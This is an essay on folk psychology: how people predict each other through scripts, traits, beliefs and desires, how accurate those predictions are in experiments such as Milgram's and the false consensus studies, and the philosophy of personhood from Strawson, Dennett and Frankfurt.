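*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* accepted *The Institutional Stance* and, according to a blog post by Bownds (2025), was inviting other researchers' replies to publish with it at the end of 2025. Tomer Ullman and Ilona Bass had already commented on a draft in *The Detection of Automatic Behavior in Other People* (2024). They agree that psychologists should look beyond mental states, but note that institutions often work by telling people what to believe and want. For example, a bank expects its tellers to want the accounts to balance. An observer who uses the bank's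 rules to work out what a teller wants is still reasoning about the teller's mind. Ullman and Bass are more interested in cases where, as they see it, the observer doesn't think about a mind at all.

### Going through the motions

Ullman and Bass's main example is a barista who asks a customer, "Do you want milk with that?" The customer doesn't normally wonder what the barista hopes to achieve by asking. Ullman and Bass think there is nothing to wonder about, because the barista is following a script rather than acting on a particular belief or desire.

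They ran two studies, with 4,528 participants in total, to find out how often people see each other this way and whether they agree about it. In the first, 2,962 Americans read a description of automatic or scripted behaviour and of reflective behaviour, in which a person thinks about what to do and responds flexibly. The participants then estimated in what percentage of their interactions in the past week the other person had behaved automatically.

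The average answer was 44.5%, but most answers clustered around 30% or 70%. Age, sex, education, income and profession did little to explain which cluster a person was in. About 1,500 people gave examples. At least 35% of these were about customer service, such as a shop owner who greets everyone with "Hi buddy" and ends by asking whether they want a receipt. Others were about doctors, bosses and spouses. One woman described her husband's "I'm paying attention script", a series of murmurs he makes while looking at his phone.

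People may have forgotten many of their dullest encounters, and the survey couldn't check whether anyone had really been acting automatically. For the second study, Ullman and Bass therefore had participants judge clips from the same set of 90 short videos of people talking, taken from advertisements, news programmes, cooking videos, lectures and other sources. Each of the 1,566 participants watched 30 clips and rated the speakers on one of five qualities: how automatic, informative, engaging, convincing or likable they seemed.

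People largely agreed about who seemed scripted. When the researchers split the participants at random into two halves and compared the average ratings of each clip, the correlation for automaticity was about 0.94. Participants took an average of 5.6 seconds to give this rating after a clip ended, about as long as for the other qualities, but they had to watch the whole clip first, so some judgements may have formed sooner than others. Speakers in advertisements seemed the most scripted. A speaker could seem scripted and still likable or convincing, and the only quality that went with seeming scripted was being informative.

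If Ullman and Bass are right, inverse planning leaves out the fact that some actions are easy to predict even though they reveal nothing about a person's goals. A barista who asks every customer about milk does so regardless of whether she likes the customer, loathes him or is thinking about her holiday. P(action | goal) is the same in each case, so an observer learns no more about her goals from the question than from a random action, despite knowing exactly what she was going to say.

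People can also make the opposite mistake and take a script for an expression of interest. Ullman and Bass mention a German colleague who was astonished that American shop workers ask how he is without wanting to know, and who wondered why they asked.

People may still attribute some goals to someone who seems scripted, and the studies don't rule this out. One man in the survey said that when his wife is looking at her phone, she agrees with him just to get him to stop talking. He offered this as an example of automatic behaviour, but he also explained it by something she wanted.

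### How much effort does mentalizing take?

People would have good reason to use simpler methods if working out what others think were hard. Shuhong Lin, Boaz Keysar and Nicholas Epley tested this in *Reflexively mindblind* (2010). Participants followed instructions from a speaker who knew less than they did, so they sometimes had to set aside their own knowledge to understand what the speaker meant. People with less working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, were worse at this. In a second experiment, people did worse when they had to attend to another task at the same time. In both experiments, participants used their own knowledge without effort but needed attention to take account of the speaker's.

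It is hard to work out what someone believes, partly because the same behaviour fits so many different beliefs. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026), in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, point out that even Maxi, the puppet whose mother moves his chocolate, could reasonably think it is somewhere other than where he left it. He may know, for instance, that his mother always prefers the other cupboard. People agree about where he will look because they make the same unstated assumptions about him. Apperly and colleagues think that people work out what someone believes by calling to mind a few possibilities and picking the one that others would find most plausible. People learn to do this by dealing with each other, which might explain why some adults are much better at it than others, although they all have the concept of belief.

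But people also seem to automatically keep track of what others can see. Dana Samson, Ian Apperly and colleagues (2010) asked adults how many dots they could see on the walls of a pictured room. The adults answered more slowly when a cartoon figure in the room could see a different number of dots, even though the figure had nothing to do with the question.

Apperly and Stephen Butterfill's proposal that people have two systems would explain both findings. The quick system needs little attention but can handle only simple facts, such as whether someone has seen an object and where she last saw it. The slower system can also handle *how* she thinks of it. Suppose a woman at a party complains about her job to a man without realising that he is her new boss. An observer's quick system can register that she has seen him, but the observer needs the slower one to register that she takes him for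 a stranger and so predict that she will keep complaining.

Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly's "How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?"*, welcomes ideas of this kind. He complains that researchers usually assume, wrongly, that a baby or a chimpanzee must either have a full theory of mind or be generalising from behaviour it has seen.

The evidence for a separate quick system is less secure than the evidence that full mentalizing takes effort. Idalmis Santiesteban, Cecilia Heyes and colleagues repeated the dots experiment with an arrow in place of the cartoon figure and got a similar delay. An arrow can't see, so the figure may simply have drawn people's attention to one side of the room. In the large eye-movement study described earlier, adults seemed to keep track of what the agent knew, but toddlers did not. Brain recordings don't settle the matter either. According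 to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2025 study found that the brains of children just under three respond to false beliefs. The researchers said this could come from one mechanism that matures with age, or from two processes that start at almost the same moment.

### Are traits and roles made of beliefs and desires?

Those who think beliefs and desires are central reply that the simpler methods depend on them. Calling a man generous partly means that he wants to help people, and calling him gullible means that he believes what he hears. Evan Westra argues in *Character and Theory of Mind* (2018) that people use traits to narrow down what someone is likely to want or believe, and then use those likely desires and beliefs to predict behaviour. Shannon Spaulding argues in *How We Understand Others* (2018) that stereotypes and social categories similarly influence what people think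 others are thinking.

Some of the research on roles supports this. In one story used by Aaron Baker and colleagues, someone in a doctor's waiting room remarks on the ulcer in the reader's stomach. Readers slowed down if the speaker was another patient, but much less if it was the doctor, presumably because a doctor would know about the ulcer. If so, the role helps readers attribute knowledge and doesn't replace that step. Silicon Canals reports two reasons for caution, however. First, readers may only have expected the doctor to talk the way doctors do. Second, in the 2026 article, the difference between the doctor and the patient disappears under the rule the researchers had chosen in advance for excluding unusually slow readings. They had a sensible reason for abandoning the rule, since it removed the delays they were looking for, but they did so after seeing the data.

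A reviewer similarly objected to Ullman and Bass that even if the barista is following a script, she is surely doing so because she wants to do her job well. Ullman and Bass answer that this desire doesn't further explain why she asks about milk. They also say that even if the desire does motivate her, the customer is unlikely to have thought of it.

Their last point seems right, and it applies to traits too. Multiplication rests on addition, but someone who remembers that five sevens are thirty-five isn't adding. Similarly, a person may need the concept of wanting in order to learn what "generous" means, but later predict, without thinking about what a generous friend wants, that he will pay for lunch. Westra and Spaulding may well be right about how knowledge of traits and groups connects with knowledge of minds, but pluralists can accept that and still say that people often make predictions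 without considering beliefs and desires.

The defenders of folk psychology have a stronger case when the simpler method is not enough on its own. A football spectator who knows which team touched the ball last can use the rules to work out which team should get the throw-in. But the referee acts on what he thinks happened, and he may give the throw-in to the wrong team if another player blocked his view. To predict that mistake, the spectator has to consider what the referee saw.

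### When people turn to beliefs and desires

Reasoning about beliefs and desires is one cognitive shortcut among several. Like the others, it ignores how the brain works. It usually takes more thought than remembering what someone did last week, but it lets people adjust their predictions to the circumstances, including new ones.

Surprise is one common reason people start thinking about someone's beliefs and desires. When the neighbour sits in a deckchair on a dry Saturday, the man next door expected something else, based on her record and her reputation for keeping her word, so he starts to wonder what she is thinking. Andrews thinks people attribute beliefs and desires largely to explain behaviour that seems odd or wrong to them, and much less to predict behaviour they already expect.

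People also need to think about beliefs and desires when no habit or script is specific enough. Apperly, Devine and Butterfill imagine a secretary, Bruno, choosing a fiftieth birthday present for his head of department, Tulip. He knows from custom that she should get a present, but not what it should be. He thinks she would enjoy a wine-tasting class most but might not want the whole office to know how much she likes wine, so he buys her opera tickets. People also need to think about beliefs and desires when they want to change what someone else does. The man next door can predict from his neighbour's habits that she will mow at nine, but to persuade her to wait until eleven he has to know what matters to her.

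People probably use whatever the situation makes obvious, rather than trying the easy methods first and thinking about minds only when those fail. Malle and Holbrook's participants inferred what a person wanted faster than they inferred anything about personality, and nobody has shown that a role comes to mind before a goal does. For a woman in uniform behind a till, the obvious thing is her job, and for a stranger running after a bus, it is that he wants to catch it.

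## How accurate are everyday predictions of other people?

When two friends agree by text to meet outside a cinema at seven and both turn up, each has correctly predicted what the other would do, though neither would call it a prediction. If one of them drives there on a two-lane road, she also relies on dozens of oncoming drivers to keep to their side as they pass within a few metres of her at fifty miles an hour. Nobody has counted how many predictions like these people make in a day or how many come true. But predictions about oncoming drivers must be right more than 99% of the time, because if even one driver in a hundred crossed into her lane, she would risk a head-on collision every few trips.

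Researchers have measured a few of these successes. Leila Dantas and colleagues reviewed 105 studies of medical appointments in 2018 and found that patients missed about 23% of them. They kept the rest, although many had booked weeks earlier and few can have been looking forward to the visit. In conversation, people predict each other much faster. Tanya Stivers and colleagues (2009) found that the average gap before an answer to a yes-or-no question was about a fifth of a second across ten languages. Preparing even one word takes roughly three times as long, so listeners must often start preparing an answer before they have heard the whole question.

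Folk psychology explains only part of this success. A driver can use the traffic rules to predict which side of the road others will drive on, without thinking about anyone's mind. But she does think about a man's mind when she sees him looking the wrong way at a junction and slows down in case he hasn't noticed her.

### Why experiments leave the successes out

A psychologist learns little from a question that everyone answers correctly. If all participants predict that a man who has just ordered a coffee will drink it, their scores can't show who understands people better or what makes people hard to understand. Experimenters therefore choose questions that many people get wrong. In *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, Epley says that people infer others' thoughts so quickly and easily that they hardly notice doing it, and that psychologists test this ability "under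 challenging circumstances".

Research on lying shows that measured accuracy depends on which statements people are asked to judge. Epley reports that across hundreds of experiments, people could tell lies from truths 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But experimenters usually make about half of the statements lies. If one statement in twenty were a lie in ordinary life, someone who believed everything would be right 95% of the time there, but about 50% of the time in the laboratory. People are bad at spotting liars, but that doesn't make it a mistake to believe a neighbour who says she will mow on Saturday.

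People are poor judges of how well they predict others, so we still need experiments to measure their accuracy. Epley and his colleagues recruited couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner rated 20 statements on a 7-point scale, including one about preferring a quiet night in to a party, and the other predicted the ratings. Random guessing would have given 2.85 exact matches. The predictors got 4.9 and thought they had got 12.6. Many of their wrong answers were probably close, since the correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.5, but they had been asked how many they got exactly right.

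### Guessing what someone is thinking

In the 1940s, Rosalind Dymond tested how well people understood each other by having them guess how someone they had just met would rate themselves on traits such as self-confidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* explains that other psychologists came to doubt this test because people could do well without learning anything about the individual they had met. For example, someone who correctly believed that Harvard graduates tend to think well of themselves could use that belief to guess a particular graduate's ratings.

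The psychologist William Ickes developed a harder test. Two people talk while a hidden or unobtrusive camera records them. They then watch the recording in separate rooms, stopping it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling and writing it down. Each then watches again, stopping wherever the other person reported something, and guesses what it was. Independent raters judge how closely each guess matches the report. Ickes calls the result *empathic accuracy* and expresses it as a percentage of the maximum possible score.

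Ickes told Bye (2011) in an interview that strangers average about 20% and close friends about 30%, while married couples do about as well as friends or slightly better. People who know only the general theme of the conversation and rely on stereotypes average about 5%. Almost nobody scores much above 60%. These percentages include partial credit for guesses that are roughly right, so a score of 20% doesn't mean that a stranger reads one thought in five correctly and misses the rest.

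The scores are low partly because people don't say everything they think. A man describing his job may be wondering what to have for dinner. In *Reading Between the Minds* (2012), Lewis and colleagues found that accuracy varied most between different thoughts of the same person, and less with who was guessing or whose thoughts they were. So accuracy seems to depend a good deal on how easy the particular thought is to guess.

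In *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021), 326 white American students watched clips of interviews with men who had grown up in the Middle East and guessed what the men were thinking. Their average accuracy score was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Students did better when their guesses stayed close to what the man was saying at the time, and also when their guesses were more stereotypical. The second result surprised the researchers, who had expected American stereotypes of Middle Eastern men to be hostile and wrong. Many of the stereotypes that other students had listed were neutral, such as liking spicy food or enjoying talking with friends.

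Hodges and Kezer also describe two earlier experiments that compared words with appearances. In one, people who could only hear a conversation guessed about as well as people who could see and hear it, and both did better than people who saw it with the words muffled. In the other, a transcript alone was more useful than a video without sound. People who think they read faces well may be getting most of their information from what others tell them.

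People sometimes attribute the wrong beliefs and feelings to others. Ickes and his colleagues had married men watch recordings of women describing their marital problems to a therapist. Men who abused their wives tended to assume that women constantly have critical and rejecting thoughts about men, and they were much less accurate than the other husbands when a woman was most upset. All the men watched the same recordings, but the abusive men misread the women because they applied a false general view of what women think.

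### What usually comes next

People do better when they predict how feelings change. In 2017 Mark Thornton and Diana Tamir compared people's expectations about emotions with records of what people had felt. Thornton explains in *Intuition for other people's emotional dynamics* that the records came mostly from studies that asked volunteers repeatedly during the day how they felt. He and Tamir used these records to calculate how often people moved between particular states from one report to the next, such as from excited to happy. Other participants were told only a person's current state and rated how likely that person was to enter another.

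The ratings closely matched the records in five data sets. According to Princeton University (2017), people who felt touchy were fairly likely to feel distressed next, and the raters expected this. The raters' expectations could also have predicted emotions up to two changes ahead better than chance. Some of these predictions are easy because a good mood usually follows a good mood, but the similarity of the two emotions didn't fully account for the raters' accuracy. Thornton points out that the raters didn't know who the person was or what was happening to them, which people usually know in real life.

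People predict others more accurately when they know them. *Can people accurately predict emotions in others?* (Majumdar, 2020) describes two studies in which first-year students at Princeton rated the emotional changes of a friend or new roommate. Close friends were more accurate than new roommates, although the roommates improved quickly. However, the researchers judged accuracy by what the friend or roommate said about their own emotions in general, so a participant who shared that person's mistaken view of themselves would have scored well.

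Predictions about emotions also become less certain the further ahead people predict. *How far in the future can we predict others’ affective states?* (Cappello, Lettieri and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in 62 people's ratings for intervals from 15 minutes to four days. This seems sensible, because more unforeseeable events can happen over a longer interval.

People differ in how well they predict others. Ma de Sousa, Schwyck and colleagues (2025), in *Loneliness is associated with unstable and distorted emotion transition predictions*, combined several studies and found that lonelier participants were less accurate about others' emotions and expected more frequent switches between good and bad moods. Such expectations might make company harder to enjoy, but people who spend less time with others might also have fewer chances to learn how their emotions change.

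People predict what others will do next with only modest accuracy. In Thornton and Tamir's (2021) *People accurately predict the transition probabilities between actions*, participants rated how likely one action was to follow another, such as running after stretching. Their averaged ratings had correlations of 0.34 to 0.38 with the real frequencies in sequences of actions from film scripts, time-use diaries, online instructions and videos. Because the data were noisy, even perfect knowledge would have given correlations of only about 0.64 to 0.86. Individual participants had lower correlations than the group average, typically between 0.13 and 0.20, presumably because averaging cancelled out some individual errors. Participants were much better at judging which actions tend to happen close together than which comes first.

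None of this required the raters to think about anyone's beliefs or desires. They may simply have remembered what tends to follow what.

### Essays written to order

Unlike most of the errors described so far, some errors go in the same direction in nearly everyone, and they are better evidence of how the method works.

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay defending or attacking Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly written by another student for a politics exam. The participants could see the exam question, which either let the writer choose a side or told him which side to take. They estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

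When the writer had chosen his side, participants' estimates of his support for Castro averaged 59.6 for the pro-Castro essay and 17.4 for the anti-Castro one. When the instructor had chosen it, they averaged 44.1 and 22.9. Participants did allow for the instructions, since the gap shrank by half, but it should have shrunk much more if the writers had no choice about what to argue. Jones and Harris wondered whether some participants had missed the instructions or doubted the story. They found the same tendency in two more experiments, including one in which some participants had to write an assigned essay themselves before judging someone else's.

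Psychologists call this the *correspondence bias*, because people infer an attitude that corresponds to the behaviour even when the situation explains it. The finding has replicated very well. In *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018), laboratories in many countries repeated a later version of the experiment with 7,197 people, using essays about the death penalty. On a 15-point scale of support for the death penalty, participants rated the writer assigned to support it at 11.0 and the writer assigned to oppose it at 4.5. The difference was 1.82 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology.

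Inferring a writer's view from an assigned essay may not be entirely a mistake. A student who has to defend a view she hates may do it badly, so a strong essay is some evidence that she holds that view. In the large replication, people did infer more from essays they found persuasive. But Jones and Harris used a deliberately mediocre essay, with a few familiar arguments and some spelling mistakes, which seems too weak to justify a gap of 21 points.

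The observers used a good general rule, that people who argue for something usually believe it, but they gave too little weight to the situation. They knew about the instructor's demand but only adjusted their first impression, when they should have discarded most of it.

### Expecting others to choose the same

In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House put four stories to 320 students, asking which of two options they would choose and what percentage of their peers would choose each. In one story, you tell a man outside a supermarket that you like shopping there. He then reveals that you were being filmed and asks you to sign a form allowing the film to be used in a television commercial. Averaged over the four stories, students who chose the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it too, while those who chose the second estimated that 48.5% would choose the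 first.

This is the *false consensus effect*. A 1985 meta-analysis found it in many kinds of study, with an average correlation of 0.31 between people's own position and their estimates. Klein and colleagues found a larger effect. Among the 7,205 people who read the supermarket story, the two groups' estimates were 69% and 43%. For a story about contesting a speeding ticket, the estimates were 72% and 49%. Since only one percentage can be correct for each story, at least one group's estimate must have been wrong by more than 10 percentage points.

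The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that it is reasonable to treat one's own choice as evidence. Someone whose only information about a question is one person's answer should expect most others to give the same answer, even if that person is herself. In the simplest calculation, she starts by treating every percentage of people who would sign, from 0 to 100, as equally likely. Her estimate should then rise to two-thirds if she would sign and fall to one-third if she wouldn't. This gap of 33 points between the two groups is larger than the one Klein and colleagues found.

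Dawes is right that a gap between the estimates of people who answered differently doesn't by itself prove anyone irrational. But some of the false consensus effect is a real error. People know a good deal about others before they hear the question, so their own answer should usually shift their estimates less than it does. Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement (1994) also found that people gave their own answer more weight than a randomly chosen stranger's, though each is a single case and equally good evidence.

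In these experiments, people's mistakes in predicting others are mostly about what others want. Everyone who reads about the supermarket has the same facts, but some people would love to be on television and others would be mortified. We would expect this mistake if people use their own minds as models, but they could also make it just by remembering their friends, who tend to be like them.

### Predicting obedience

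In 1963 Stanley Milgram published the best-known case in which nearly everyone predicted wrongly. He told 40 men from around New Haven that they were in a study of memory and had to give a man in the next room an electric shock for each wrong answer. The 30 switches were labeled from 15 to 450 volts. The other man was an accomplice and the shocks were fake. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

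Milgram described his obedience experiment to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of a hundred would give shocks all the way up to 450 volts. Their average answer was about one, and nobody said more than three. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men did. Psychiatrists who heard about a later version predicted that about one person in a thousand would reach 450 volts, but about 62% did.

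Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment in 2009. For ethical reasons he stopped everyone at 150 volts, the point at which the accomplice first demands to be let out. Seventy per cent were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in the matching version of Milgram's experiment. Most of Milgram's participants who passed that point had continued to the end, although Burger's study can't show that his would have. Predictions don't improve much when people know more about the set-up. Günter Bierbrauer (1979) had people watch a re-enactment in which a participant obeyed to the end, and they still greatly underestimated how many others would do the same.

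The forecasters seem to have been right that the men didn't want to hurt anyone, since many of Milgram's participants sweated, trembled and begged to stop. But the forecasters underrated the situation. A calm man in a lab coat kept insisting, each shock was only 15 volts stronger than the last, and there was never an obvious moment to refuse. The forecasters may also have been wrong about what the men believed. Some participants said afterwards that they had doubted the shocks were real, and others may have trusted that a university wouldn't let anyone come to harm. Disbelief can't be the whole explanation, though, or the men would have had little reason to be so distressed.

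### Should science replace folk psychology?

In his 1981 paper, Churchland accepts that people predict each other remarkably well, but he thinks folk psychology is a theory, and a bad one by the standards we apply to other theories. His case against it doesn't depend on errors in everyday predictions. His position is called *eliminative materialism* because he expects a mature neuroscience to eliminate beliefs and desires from our account of the mind, much as chemistry got rid of the spirits that alchemists found in metals.

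He makes three complaints. First, folk psychology leaves too much unexplained. It offers almost no explanation of why we sleep, how we retrieve a memory in an instant, how a child learns before it has language, what goes wrong in mental illness, or how anyone manages to hit a moving car with a snowball. Second, it has stagnated. People no longer explain the wind and the sea by attributing desires to them, but they still explain each other much as the ancient Greeks did, and hardly any better. Third, it doesn't fit with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience are merging into one account of human beings, and nobody has found a place in it for beliefs.

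In *Folk Psychology Is Here to Stay* (1985), Terence Horgan and James Woodward reply that they see no reason for a single theory to explain both why a woman crosses the road and how she judges the distance to the kerb by sight. If other parts of psychology explain sleep and vision, folk psychology is no worse for not explaining them. They also argue that folk psychology has changed. People now explain behaviour by unconscious motives much more readily than they used to, and psychologists have built new theories using the concepts of belief and desire, including some about the errors described above. On whether folk psychology fits with neuroscience, they think beliefs could be real causes even if no well-defined kind of brain state corresponded to each one.

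Other philosophers doubt that folk psychology competes with neuroscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "heavy-duty" versions, on which beliefs are inner states that cause behaviour, from "light-duty" ones, which don't commit people to any view about what is in the head. Churchland's third complaint threatens only the heavy-duty versions. And if McGeer is right that people use folk psychology mainly to regulate each other's behaviour, its inability to explain sleep is not a failure, because explaining sleep is not part of its purpose.

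Fodor, a strong realist about beliefs and desires, relies on the success of folk psychology. If people had no beliefs or desires, it would be very odd that a stranger could find him at an airport by assuming he had some. This is a good argument, but it isn't conclusive, because a false theory can predict well. Astronomers who put the earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets quite well for more than a thousand years. Churchland still has to explain why folk psychology works, but the explanation need not be that it is true. People might, for example, learn to behave in ways that fit it.

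Horgan and Woodward's argument about scope is stronger than Churchland's. His list is still useful, because it identifies cases where people should stop reasoning about beliefs and desires. If a friend can't sleep, forgets her own address or hears voices, her beliefs and desires won't explain why. But the two people at the cinema can't yet use neuroscience to predict each other's arrival.

### Where the method can be trusted

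The cinema-goers had an easier task than Ickes's participants, who had to guess what another person was thinking. The cinema-goers had told each other what they would do, both had been to cinemas before, and each needed to predict only that the other would arrive. A woman waiting for her friend can be almost sure that the friend will come and still have no idea what the friend is thinking about on the bus.

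People are also better at predicting what a group thinks of them on average than what each member thinks. Epley describes experiments in which members of a group predicted how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence and friendliness. Their predictions correlated at 0.55 with the group's average rating, but at only 0.13 with individual members' ratings. For example, a man may know that his colleagues generally think he is clever but have little idea which of them disagree.

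The method is least reliable when it depends on something the other person hasn't revealed and the predictor hasn't experienced, such as an unusual taste or the pressure of a situation the predictor has only heard about. People can also overestimate their accuracy. In another experiment that Epley describes, people watched videos and judged whether the speakers were lying about having HIV. They thought they were right 70% of the time but were right only 52% of the time, and more information about the speaker made them more confident but not more accurate.

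In cases like these, it helps to ask the person, if they are likely to know the answer and have no reason to hide it. Asking wouldn't have helped with Milgram's experiment, because hardly anyone who hears about it expects that they would obey. The best guide there is a record of what other people did. Someone who has read Milgram's results and assumes that the next forty people will behave like the last forty will predict them far better than the psychiatrists did.

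## What does the concept of a person add to prediction?

A chess player can predict a computer's moves from its goals by taking the intentional stance, without treating it as a person. If it takes her queen, she doesn't resent it, and she can't ask it to justify the move or promise to go easier on her tomorrow. Her neighbour can take the same stance towards her, but he also holds her to what she says. If she told him she would mow on Saturday and doesn't, he feels entitled to ask why.

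Holding people to their word helps us predict them, because people behave differently when they know that others will do it. Someone who can ask for reasons and promises can also find out and influence things that the chess player can't.

### One thing, two kinds of description

In his 1959 book *Individuals*, P. F. Strawson argued that the concept of a person is more basic than the idea of a body with a mind added. That idea implies that an observer meets a body first and then has to infer that there is a mind in it. As Philosophy Now quotes him, a person is neither "an animated body" nor "an embodied anima", meaning a soul that happens to have a body. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* (2009), he thought that we can't avoid using a few core concepts, including "person", and don't have to justify them by reducing them to anything simpler.

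Strawson divided descriptions of people into two kinds. Some, such as "weighs sixty kilos" or "is in the garden", could also apply to a material object. Others, such as "wants short grass", imply a mind. Both kinds apply to the same neighbour, and Strawson argued that they must, because nobody could talk about mental states without being able to say whose they were. Other people would have no way to pick out a mind with no body or location.

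Strawson also held that many mental descriptions have two uses. According to a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, people apply them to themselves without observing their own behaviour, and to others by observing theirs. The neighbour doesn't need to watch her own hands to know that she is trying to start the mower, while the man next door knows it because he can see her pulling the cord. Strawson thought that such behaviour could be adequate grounds for the description, not just a clue to something hidden.

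The argument concerns what our concepts require, so it can't show that anyone's judgements about other people are right, but it describes everyday prediction well. When Fodor's host expects him on the 3 p.m. flight, he predicts where Fodor's body will be from what Fodor intends. He doesn't need a theory of how the two are connected, because he thinks of Fodor as one thing that both intends and travels. But as Frankfurt objected, this concept of a person also covers animals, so it doesn't yet include being answerable for one's actions.

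### Resentment and excuses

Three years later, in his British Academy lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson (1962) took up answerability. He asked whether people could go on blaming each other if they became convinced that every action was the inevitable result of earlier causes. He began with how much people care about each other's attitudes. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way.

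Resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings are all responses to the goodwill or ill will that people show each other. Strawson called being open to these responses the participant attitude. When you take the objective attitude, you see someone as a thing to manage, cure, train or avoid. You can still feel fear, pity and even some kinds of love, but not resentment or gratitude. Strawson says you can fight or negotiate with a person you see this way, but you can't quarrel or reason with him.

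Excuses such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" remove the resentment but leave the relationship as it was, while "He's only a child" suggests that resentment was never appropriate. Strawson's distinction matters for prediction, although he wasn't writing about it. If a friend misses a film because her train broke down, you can still rely on her when she says she will come next week. But if she missed it because she has dementia and no longer remembers what she arranges, her saying so is little evidence that she will, and you may need to collect her yourself.

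People can also take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults to escape the strains of involvement, to make policy, or out of curiosity. Strawson thinks they can't keep it up for long. For example, an engineer designing a road junction may treat drivers as a flow to be managed, then get angry at one of them on the way home.

In his account of blame, Strawson says that people take the objective attitude towards someone because he is, say, deluded or very young, not because they have discovered that his behaviour has causes. For all they know, everyone's behaviour has causes. If Strawson is right, having a complete causal model of his neighbour's brain wouldn't by itself give the man next door a reason to stop holding her to her word. His ignorance of how her brain works makes it useful to treat her as a person, but it isn't his reason for doing so.

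Beglin (2024), in *The Participant Attitude and the Moral Psychology of Responsibility*, reports that philosophers widely regard Strawson's account of the participant attitude as incomplete at best. Strawson himself called the contrast crude. Parents can't take either attitude wholeheartedly towards a small child, and he describes their early scolding and praising as rehearsals that gradually turn into the real thing. (McGeer and Zawidzki would count this as mindshaping.)

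### Larry Ellison and the lawnmower

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill once recommended taking the objective attitude towards Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle. In a remark quoted on Simon Willison's blog, he advised people not to anthropomorphise Ellison but to think of him as they would a lawnmower. A "lawnmower can't hate you", so nobody concludes that it bears them a grudge when it cuts off a hand that gets in its way.

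Cantrill was joking, and the comparison may not be fair to Ellison. But someone who follows the advice gives up the participant attitude while keeping the intentional stance, though the two usually go together. She stops looking for goodwill or malice and takes precautions instead. To negotiate with Oracle, she still has to ask what its managers want and what they know about her alternatives, much as a chess player asks what the computer is trying to do.

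Thinking of Oracle as a lawnmower could save a customer from taking a price rise as an insult and spending a week wondering what she did to cause it. But it could also discourage her from reasoning with the company, since someone who is sure that the other side won't listen to reasons is unlikely to offer any. And she can't follow the advice completely, because if she signs a contract, she expects somebody at Oracle to answer for breaking it, which she wouldn't expect of a lawnmower.

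### Dennett's six conditions

Dennett divides the distance between a chess computer and a person into six conditions, each of which he thinks a person must meet.

1. A person is rational.
2. Others can attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to a person.
3. Being a person depends partly on others taking a certain stance towards one.
4. A person can take that stance in return.
5. A person can communicate in words.
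6. A person is conscious in a special way, which Dennett takes to be a kind of self-consciousness.

Being rational, having mental states and being the object of a stance are all conditions that concern prediction, and Dennett thinks they come together as parts of the intentional stance. The chess computer meets all three. A potted ivy barely meets them too, if someone correctly predicts that it will grow around a corner by assuming that it "wants" the light.

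Reciprocity requires beliefs or desires about someone else's beliefs or desires. Peter Ashley wrote to Dennett about his dog, who wanted the chair he was sitting in. She whimpered at him without success, then went to the front door and scratched it. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair. She seems to have meant to give him a false belief, but Dennett points out that she may only have learned that scratching the door makes Ashley walk to it, which wouldn't require any idea of what he was thinking. Dennett would have been more impressed if she had tried something new, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously.

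An observer therefore attributes reciprocity when nothing simpler predicts the behaviour. The attribution still serves prediction, and reciprocity needn't involve treating anybody well. A poker player who bluffs, for example, has to think about what the others believe. Dennett also cites the observation that a murderer, unlike some people who commit manslaughter, treats the victim as a person.

Language brings people closer to being answerable to each other. Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that a speaker means something when she intends to produce a response in her hearers partly by getting them to recognise that intention. In Dennett's example, a father leaves out some china that his daughter has broken so that his wife will see it. His wife learns what happened, but he hasn't told her anything, because she could have learned it without realising that he meant her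 to. Similarly, if the neighbour left her fuel can on the lawn on Friday evening, the man next door could infer that she plans to mow, but he would have no complaint if she didn't. If she tells him that she will mow, he has to trust her, and she can be sincere or insincere. Dennett argues that speech would fail in its purpose if people couldn't normally trust each other's words, so sincerity is the standard for it.

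Dennett connects self-consciousness with responsibility through Elizabeth Anscombe's work on intention. A person who is aware of what she is doing can say what she is doing and why. Others can then argue with her reasons, and she may change her mind. Dennett thinks that someone who can't listen to reason about a matter can't be responsible for it. Because his neighbour can respond to reasons, the man next door could get her out of her deckchair by telling her that the couple with the baby had gone out, but he couldn't have got a chess computer to move its rook by pointing out that it had overlooked something.

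### Wanting to want something

Harry Frankfurt proposed a narrower test in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Many animals want things, but people also want to have or not to have certain desires, and want some desires rather than others to govern what they do. Frankfurt called a creature without wants of this last kind a *wanton*, and he classed all nonhuman animals and small children as wantons.

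Frankfurt's best-known illustration compares two drug addicts. One, the unwilling addict, hates his craving and wants it not to move him to act. The other, a wanton, craves the drug and has no view about whether he should. As course notes from Pomona College explain, Frankfurt thinks neither has free will, because the unwilling addict's will isn't the one he wants and the wanton doesn't want any particular will.

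Frankfurt used his example of the two addicts to discuss freedom, but it also bears on prediction. An observer may expect both men to take the drug if it is in front of them tonight, but should expect them to behave differently over a few months. The unwilling addict may give his bank card to his sister, move away from his dealer, or listen if somebody suggests a clinic. An observer who knew only how strongly each man craved the drug would have no reason to expect any of this.

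Dennett thinks that people change their own desires much as they change each other's, with arguments, threats and bribes. He therefore thinks self-consciousness depends on language, since a person has to be able to ask himself for his reasons before he can argue with them.

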